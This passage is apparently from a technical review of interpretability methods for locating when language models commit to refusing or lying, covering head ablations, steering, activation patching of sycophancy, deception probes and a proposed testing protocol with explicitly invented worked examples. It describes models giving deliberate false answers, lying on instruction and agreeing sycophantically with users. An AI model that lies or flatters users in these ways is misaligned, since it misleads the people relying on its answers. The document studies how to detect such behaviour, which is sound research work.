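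The 12 heads may also carry the instruction rather than anything specific to lying. One test is to ask the model for an Australian city other than the capital, so that "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are honest answers drawn from much the same set of words as the lies. If the model still said "Canberra" with the heads removed, the ablation would have weakened its ability to follow the instruction even when the instruction didn't call for a lie.

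Steering had a smaller effect. The researchers took the main direction separating lying from truthful prompts across 200 pairs and added it at layers 10 to 15. Steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers under an instruction to lie from 20% to 60%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Steering towards honesty also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 61.3% to 59.7%. The ablations showed a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but in later layers.

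### Removing the heads that write answer letters

Epifantsev and colleagues used ablation to test their claim that choosing an answer letter suppresses refusal on hazardous multiple-choice questions. They measured how much each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly raises the logits of A, B, C and D, and removed the ten that raised them most. They did this on separate questions that the model mostly refuses in open form but answers correctly in multiple-choice form.

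The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64–0.65, and the probability of "I", which opens a refusal, rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. The result was similar whether the researchers set the heads to zero or to their average on open questions that the model never refused.

This is a well-controlled ablation, and it shows that these heads help the letters. But it doesn't show that they were holding back a refusal. All next tokens share a total probability of 1, so lowering the letters must raise something else. Suppose the four letters start with 97.2% of the probability between them (an invented figure) and the ablation lowers each letter's logit by 2.07, leaving every other logit unchanged:

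| Token | Before ablation | Observed after ablation | Calculated from lower letter logits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | 0.77 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.64 |
| "I" | 0.007–0.008 | about 0.05 | 0.05 |

The calculation reproduces both changes without changing the refusal signal. If the ablation had released a suppressed refusal, the logit for "I" should rise, both in absolute terms and relative to other non-letter tokens such as "The". Checking for these two changes would distinguish the explanations.

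Even after the ablation, a letter remains far more likely than "I". "I" is a good marker of refusal on open questions, but after a request for a letter it could also begin an answer, such as "I think the answer is B". The removed heads are in layers 24 to 31, well after the correct letter has risen, so the experiment doesn't test the early competition that the lens curves suggested. In Qwen3-8B, the letter was much harder to dislodge and refusal did not return, so Epifantsev and colleagues limit their causal claim to Llama.

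Their experiments on the refusal direction test refusal more directly. In Llama, removing the direction lowered the refusal rate on ordinary harmful prompts, and adding it raised the rate. On the multiple-choice questions, removing it barely changed the probability of the correct letter, so the direction doesn't seem to encode the answer. On the open-ended versions of these questions, removing it lowered the probability of "I".

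They also varied the prompt and found that the request to reply with only a letter had the largest effect. In Llama, adding this request cut the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05, while describing the question as multiple-choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The request makes a letter the only acceptable reply, so some of this drop would occur even if the model assessed the hazard the same way.

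### Three explanations for a wrong answer

A model can also give false answers when a question comes with a sign of harmful intent. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions and reported the work in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early results from Anthropic. The model answered all of them correctly when they were asked alone, but only 48.1% of them after a statement that the user meant to do harm.

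They worked with features, which are directions in the activations that respond to a recognisable kind of content. One set of features responds to correct answers. Certain attention heads normally use these to find the right option and carry its letter forward. Goel and colleagues considered three explanations:

| Explanation | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model comes to treat the wrong answer as true | Which option activates the correct-answer features more | The right one, in about 93% of cases |
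| The heads select the right answer and a later component flips it | Which option the heads attend to | Frequently the wrong one |
| Refusal features interfere with the heads | Accuracy after suppressing one refusal feature | It rose to 93% |

The first result is a reading, which couldn't have settled the matter alone. In the intervention, weakening a single refusal feature brought back most of the right answers, and so did suppressing it only where some middle-layer heads use it. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because a damaged model would not normally improve from 48% to 93%. Probability spread across several valid answers is also unlikely, since each question has two options and one right answer in both conditions.

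The accuracy of 48.1% fits the researchers' account, in which the refusal signal disrupts the heads' attention and the wrong option often scores slightly higher. With two options, guessing gives 50%, while a model that reliably chose the false answer would score close to zero. But an average near 50% could also come from a mix of questions the model always gets right and questions it always gets wrong.

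These answers count as lies under the definition used here, because the model can answer the same questions correctly when asked plainly. But in the proposed mechanism, a signal that would normally produce a refusal disturbs the model's choice between two letters, one of which marks a false answer, without any plan to deceive.

The refusal feature seems to act through features that detect harm, but suppressing those harm features on the correct option didn't reliably restore the right answer. Strengthening them on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings like preliminary results presented at a lab meeting.

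### Patching away agreement with the user

A natural baseline for sycophancy is the same question without the user's opinion. Wang and colleagues used this comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Copying an activation from the run without an opinion into the run with a wrong opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%.

They made these patches at layer 32, the last layer of that model. Copying the last layer's activation is close to copying the output, so the answer would change no matter where in the network the preference had formed. The induced rate of 47% is also close to the 46–49% at which Llama agreed with users who stated both an opinion and their level of expertise. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they patched layer 27 of 28, which is the last layer if numbering starts at 0 and the second-to-last if it starts at 1. The experiments confirm that the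 final activations determine the answer, but they can't show that earlier layers had computed the truth and then overridden it.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified heads in the same Llama model that carry the user's opinion to the last token. Replacing the outputs of the four most influential heads with their outputs from the plain run cut sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%, and patching more heads added little. The rate could only fall, because the test contained only questions on which the model had agreed with the user, so the paper also reports results on plain questions. Removing one head could raise accuracy under a wrong opinion by up to 44%, while the largest loss on plain questions was 6%. The heads therefore probably carry the opinion, since removing heads needed for answering in general should have reduced accuracy on plain questions more.

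*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched every head separately for sycophancy and for instructed lying, using different questions for each. The heads' effects on the two behaviours correlated at 0.49 to 0.93 in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. This suggests that sycophancy and lying share some mechanisms. But heads that help to produce any short answer, or that carry any instruction or hint from the prompt to the reply, would also raise the correlation.

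### How well the lenses agree in reasoning models

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point when models settle on an answer while still writing out their reasoning. They used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token at the end of each step, and counted a model as committed when that probability was above 0.3.

The logit-lens readings were checked against a tuned lens and Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a different prompt and has the model describe its content. The logit lens and the tuned lens agreed on whether the model had committed at least 99.2% of the time in each of four combinations of model and test. The logit lens and Patchscopes agreed on 75.6% of steps in the middle layers and 74.7% at the last layer, over 8,864 steps in all.

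The high agreement with the tuned lens may partly reflect steps where neither lens showed the answer. For example, if both lenses showed the answer at 0.8% of steps and only one showed it at another 0.8%, they would agree at 99.2% of all steps but disagree at half of the steps where at least one showed the answer. This may be why Ruscio and Thompson found much less overlap when they counted only the failures that were readable with at least one lens.

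In nearly all the steps where Patchscopes and the logit lens disagreed, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative. But at the last layer the logit lens reproduces the model's real output, so the disagreement there can't be an error in the lens. The next token at the end of a reasoning step usually starts another sentence, so the answer can have a low probability just because it comes later in the text. Patchscopes can find information that the model holds but won't output next.

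### Removing the direction of an answer

Li and colleagues then tested whether the answer's direction affects the output. They took the output-matrix direction d for the correct token, scaled it to length 1 and changed a layer's vector to

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

The researchers tried α at 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. At α = 1, the formula removes the component along d. At α = 5, it reverses the component and makes it four times as large as the original, and at α = 10, nine times as large. The larger settings therefore push against the answer, which is a stronger intervention than removing support for it.

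The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles whose answers are often invented words such as "wumpus". Changing a layer 86% of the way through the network switched the answer between right and wrong in 11 of 20 cases (55%). Across the other combinations, the peak effect ranged from 0% to 40%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that picking the strongest setting may overstate the effects, and they describe no comparison with random directions.

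Some outputs were also garbled. At α = 10, one reply broke down into repetitions of "ump". Another kept its sentence structure but misspelled "wumpus" as "wumpu". A check for the exact word would count that misspelling as a changed answer, though the model had probably reached the same conclusion. The model had answered 98.3% of these puzzles correctly, so almost any disturbance would show up as a switch from right to wrong.

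A cleaner experiment with random controls would show that the direction helps the model produce a particular word. It would provide little evidence about deception, because the same direction makes that word more likely in a true answer, a lie or a quotation. If a model is about to lie that Sydney is the capital of Australia, removing the direction for "Sydney" may make it say "Melbourne", which is also a lie.

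## How to test whether a reading shows a decision

A test for a decision has to track the kind of answer rather than the exact answer, because a model can swap one lie for another and still be lying. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines commitment this way. Its finite-answer theory measures time in generated tokens, so it needs some changes before it applies to layers.

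### Commitment while a model writes

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct short arithmetic problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a few lines of working and put its verdict, yes or no, at the end. At each token of the working, they computed how likely the model was to continue with each verdict. A verdict can have several wordings, so they added up the probabilities of all of them:

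S(a) = ln Σ P(wording of a | text so far)

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

This projects the model's output onto a finite set of answers and ignores everything else it might write. The model has committed at the first token that meets three conditions:

1. The leading verdict is the one that the model eventually gives.
2. The margin, |δ|, is at least 2, which gives the leader about 88% of the projected probability.
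3. The lead doesn't change sides before the verdict appears.

The number of tokens between commitment and the visible verdict is the lead time. Zhang and colleagues measured it in their main experiment and again with templates that software could parse more reliably:

| Task | Lead time, main experiment | Lead time, stricter templates |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 tokens | 3.5 tokens |
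| Same task, reworded prompt | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same task, other words for yes and no | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The definition includes only commitments that come before the verdict, so every lead time is at least one token, and a positive average is not a finding. The length of the lead time is informative, but it depends heavily on the template.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule without the third condition, under which a run counts as committed as soon as the margin reaches 2 and the same verdict has led for three tokens. On the three versions of the even-or-odd task, the leading verdict at that point matched the final one in only 51–52% of runs, about the rate expected by chance.

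Commitment to an answer doesn't show that the answer is true. In the main experiment, the model got 10 of the 64 comparison problems wrong, and 8 of those 10 runs met all three conditions. Their average lead time was 18.6 tokens, compared with 32.9 for the correct runs, and their final margin was 6.2, compared with 13.8. Eight cases are too few to show that these differences can be used to spot errors. They were also honest mistakes, so they don't show what commitment to a lie looks like.

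### From tokens to layers

To use the theory on layers, a researcher fixes the token position, usually the last token before the reply, and moves through the network. For two kinds of response A and B, with set masses m_A and m_B at layer ℓ, the equivalent of δ is

D_ℓ = ln m_A(ℓ) − ln m_B(ℓ)

The commitment depth is the first layer where D has its final sign and an absolute value of at least 2, provided the sign never changes afterwards. The last layer replaces the visible verdict.

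Some of the theory's precision is lost with a lens, which estimates probabilities for one token, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the model's real probabilities for whole phrases. If refusals and answers share an opening, the researcher has to append that opening to the prompt and read the next position. The projection also hides the listed answers' total probability, which can be tiny in the middle layers.

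Responses of a third kind, such as evasions, need a separate rule. Zhang and colleagues leave cases with more than two answers to future work. A reasonable extension is to require the leading answer to beat the runner-up by a margin of 2.

The threshold limits how far the top token and the set mass can disagree. If the strongest refusal word is less likely than "Sure", then n refusal words together are less than n times as likely as "Sure", so D is below ln n and can reach 2 only if n is at least 8. With fewer refusal words, the top token can still come from the set with less total probability, but D will be too small to count as commitment.

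### Build the answer sets from sampled replies

The first step is to sample many full replies to each prompt, grade them by kind and list their first tokens. The grades should be based on the replies, not the prompts, because a model may answer a harmful prompt. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 37.3% of the harmful prompts among the 11,000 labelled prompts behind *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. That work also had to count two versions of "I can't", because the apostrophe has two Unicode forms.

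For lies, the researcher should also ask the model the plain question several times. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five replies to each plain question to check that the model answered consistently.

The list of first tokens for refusals will usually be shorter than the list for compliant answers. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and analysing dialogue agents, found that the most likely first token in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmless requests, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26.

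In a reasoning model, a study of refusal should read the start of the final answer, because the first token of the output starts the reasoning. *First Token Matters* (2026) used the logit lens on such a model and found that openings like "Okay" rank highest in the deep layers whether or not the model eventually refuses. In one reading, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 at the last layer. When a study covers several models, Jayabahu recommends locating positions by the template's markers, because "three tokens from the end" falls on different kinds of token in different templates.

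Wording can still affect the result. When Zhang and colleagues rescored their stricter runs with bare labels instead of full verdict lines, the leading verdict changed at up to 11% of positions, depending on the task.

### Report four numbers at every layer

The second step is to report, for each layer:

- the mass of each set and their sum, the coverage
- the entropy within each set, which the chain rule separates from uncertainty about the kind of response
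- the log-odds D
- a size-corrected version, D* = D − ln(n_A / n_B), where n_A and n_B are the lengths of the two lists

D* is zero when every listed token has the same logit, so it removes the advantage of a longer list. But D* compares the average token on each side, so it is again affected by how probability is spread across tokens. If one true answer has probability 0.1 and eight lies have probability 0.1 each, D* is zero, although a lie is eight times as likely. D* is therefore the safer reading when coverage is low, and D is safer when coverage is high.

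A minimum coverage, chosen in advance, prevents a commitment from resting on noise. The examples below require 0.5.

### Add benign prompts with the same spread

The third step is to match the lies or refusals with prompts that the model answers honestly and that have the same number of valid answers. For example, a lie with eight possible wordings needs a comparison prompt with eight acceptable answers. The prompts also need to match on entropy, since a model may put nearly all its probability on one of the eight. The effective number of answers is 2^H, where H is the entropy in bits within the set of valid answers. For eight answers, it is 8 if the probability is evenly split and close to 1 if one answer dominates.

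*Entropy-Lens* (2025) plots the change in entropy at each layer beside the change in the number of candidate tokens, so its method can be used to check the match throughout the network. It also found that entropy profiles help to predict whether a model's multiple-choice answer is correct. The benign prompts should therefore be ones that the model answers correctly. Otherwise, its ordinary errors will also make the entropy profiles differ.

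Prompts can also differ in their wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* checked for this by training classifiers to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would admit ignorance or give a wrong answer. The classifiers used features such as the question's words, length and subject. A probe on the model's activations was more accurate than the best of these classifiers by 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 in Qwen3-1.7B. In Llama 3.2 3B the gain was 2.2 points, within the variation between test splits, so most of what that probe detected may have been present in the question.

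### Allow only one answer

The fourth step is to rerun the prompts with only one permitted wording for each kind of response. For example, a system prompt might require every refusal to start with "Sorry" and every answer with "Sure". The top-token and set-mass readings should then nearly agree, and any late switch caused by the choice between wordings should disappear.

However, the instruction can change the behaviour under study, as the letter-only request did with Llama's refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues found the same effect with three phrasings, whether the request was in the system prompt or the user's message. The instruction therefore has to allow a form for each kind of response, and the researcher has to sample full replies again. If the share of refusals or lies has moved by more than a few percentage points, the restricted run no longer measures the same behaviour.

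### Randomise the codes and freeze the probe

A probe can learn the output word instead of the kind of answer. The fifth step removes that cue by assigning new letters to the answers in every prompt, as Jayabahu did. The lie rate then needs to be calculated separately for each true answer. Two of the models Jayabahu trained seemed to lie to rivals 47% and 54% of the time, but each gave rivals the same value whatever the truth was, so its answers were false about half the time.

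The researcher then trains a probe on prompts with one permitted answer, freezes it and applies it to prompts with many. Also reporting the score of a newly trained probe helps to interpret a failure of the frozen one. Zhang and colleagues predicted δ from the activations with a correlation of 0.95 for prompts in the same format, but only 0.44 when they trained on the other formats and tested on the reworded prompt. Training on all three formats together brought the correlation back to 0.95, so the activations still contained the information. A drop in a frozen probe's score can therefore mean that the direction has moved, and doesn't by itself indicate spread.

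### Intervene and read the whole reply

The last step is to change the signal and grade full replies again, with random changes of the same size as a control. A probe is a poor guide to which features to change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, first by their alignment with a deception probe and then by their estimated effect on the choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common. Two or three would be expected by chance, but the probe ranking still missed most of the features with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

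Jayabahu similarly found that a probe recovered the truth perfectly in one model that always lied to rivals. But adding the probe's direction to the model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

When an intervention changes the opening of an answer, a useful control is to force that opening directly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* steered Qwen3-1.7B along three directions, and each made most wrong answers start like an admission of ignorance, usually with "As". Only about a third became real admissions. Writing the same opening for the model, without changing its activations, gave the same rate, so the steering had done no more than supply the first word.

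### Worked example: a late refusal that disappears

The numbers in this example and the next are invented. A 32-layer model refuses 200 requests, and sampling yields ten refusal openings and ten answer openings. The lists have equal lengths, so D and D* are the same. For simplicity, every prompt gives the same readings:

| Layer | Top refusal word | "Sure" | Refusal mass | Answer mass | D (refusal) | Entropy within refusals |
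|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.32 bits |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 3.32 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 3.32 |
| 24 | 0.085 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.14 | 3.32 |
| 28 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 2.27 | 1.88 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 2.42 | 0.49 |

At layer 20, refusals already have eight times the probability of answers, and D barely changes afterwards. The usual plot seems to show a later switch from answering to refusing, because "Sure" is the top token until layer 24 and "Sorry" replaces it by layer 28, with a probability of 0.60. Between those layers, the entropy within refusals falls as "Sorry" pulls ahead of the other nine openings.

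The remaining steps support the same conclusion. When the model is asked for a greeting that could begin with any of ten equally good words, the entropy over those words falls at the same layers. When "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only permitted openings, "Sorry" leads from layer 16 and its margin reaches 2 at layer 20. Frozen probes that predict which borderline requests the model will refuse score 0.93 at layer 20 and 0.94 at layer 28. Replacing what layers 25 to 28 add with their average on harmless prompts spreads the probability over all ten openings again, but lowers the refusal rate only from 90% to 89%.

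So the switch at layer 28 is a choice of words. The readings at layer 20 might reflect only that the model has recognised a harmful request, so proving that it decides there would require an intervention at that layer.

### Worked example: a late lie that remains

In the second data set, a prompt tells the same model to lie about the capital of Australia. The set of truths has one token, "Canberra", and the set of lies has eight other cities:

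| Layer | "Canberra" | Top false city | Mass of lies | Coverage | D (lie) | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 2.08 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.28 | −0.92 | −3.00 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.68 | −2.01 | −4.09 |
| 24 | 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.67 | −1.52 | −3.60 |
| 28 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.08 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 3.14 | 1.06 |

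Layers 12 and 28 have the same D and the same D*, but only the layer 28 reading counts as evidence of a decision. The nine cities together have 90% of the probability at layer 28 but less than 2% at layer 12, where D merely reflects the longer list.

Between layers 24 and 28, the total probability of the lies rises from 0.12 to 0.80, and D changes sign and doesn't change back. The entropy within the lies barely changes, from 3.00 to 2.96 bits. The model chooses a particular city later, and that choice is still incomplete at the last layer, so here the change in the kind of answer can't be a side effect of settling on a word.

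The benign match is a request for an Australian city other than the capital. In this invented case, the eight other cities lead Canberra from layer 16 onwards, with no reversal. A real model might behave differently, since Rana's banned words also rose and then fell in the late layers. If Canberra did the same on the benign request, the reversal would be a sign of avoiding an obvious word, not of lying.

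With only "Canberra" and "Sydney" permitted, D still changes sign between layers 24 and 28. Under the same instruction to lie, the model sometimes tells the truth, and frozen probes separate those runs from the lies with an AUROC of 0.56 at layer 24 and 0.93 at layer 28. Replacing what layers 25 to 28 add with the average of what they add on honest runs of other questions cuts the lie rate from 92% to 31%. A random change of the same size leaves it at 90%, and accuracy on plain questions stays at 97%. The average comes from other questions because an honest run of the same question could copy "Canberra" back in.

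### Varying only the number of answers

The most direct test would change the number of valid answers while keeping refusal or lying fixed. Searches of preprints found no study that does this, though they did not extend to the wider web.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) comes closest to a test of spread. It tested models that choose from a list, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which can decline to choose. That model refused 46% of lists of random choices, 5% of lists of identical copies and 4% of most other lists. When the researchers took one refused request and added a passage that fitted the query, the model answered. Adding a valid answer therefore removed the refusal, but a test of spread has to keep the refusal constant. The model also gave no probabilities or reason when it refused.

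For lying, the missing experiment could use lists of ten cities, of which one, five or nine are in Australia. Researchers would ask for an Australian city and tell the model to answer either honestly or falsely. Random letters would stand for the cities, so the same tokens would serve as truths and as lies. Suppose that they train a probe only on lists with one Australian city, where honest runs have one valid answer and lying runs have nine. The other lists then separate two explanations for its success:

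| Australian cities | Valid truths | Valid lies | AUROC if the probe detects lying | AUROC if it counts answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

These values are idealised, and a probe that mixes the two cues would give values in between. Researchers would have to check that the effective number of answers changes with the list. They would also need to include honest requests for a city outside Australia, because a probe that classifies those as lies is detecting a kind of answer rather than dishonesty.

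Refusals are harder to test because the question does not specify their wording. One option is a system prompt that lists one, three or ten permitted openings for refusals and, separately, for answers. Only requests whose sampled refusal rate stays the same in all nine combinations would be usable. Many requests might be excluded, since format instructions can suppress refusal.

### What each explanation predicts

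| Step | Only the spread changes | The kind of response changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample full replies | Openings vary more or less, but the share of refusals or lies stays the same | The share of refusals or lies changes |
| Compare the top token with set mass | The top token switches sides and D does not | D changes sign, reaches the margin and stays there |
| Measure entropy within the set | It changes at the layer of the apparent decision | It need not change at that layer |
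| Add matched benign prompts | They give the same curve or probe score | They give a different one |
| Permit one answer of each kind | The late switch disappears | The switch stays at about the same depth |
| Randomise the codes | The effect disappears if it came from particular words | The effect remains |
| Apply a frozen probe to other answer counts | AUROC falls to 0.5 when the counts match and below it when they reverse | AUROC stays high |
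| Intervene, with random controls | The wording changes and the share of refusals or lies does not | The share changes more than under a random change |
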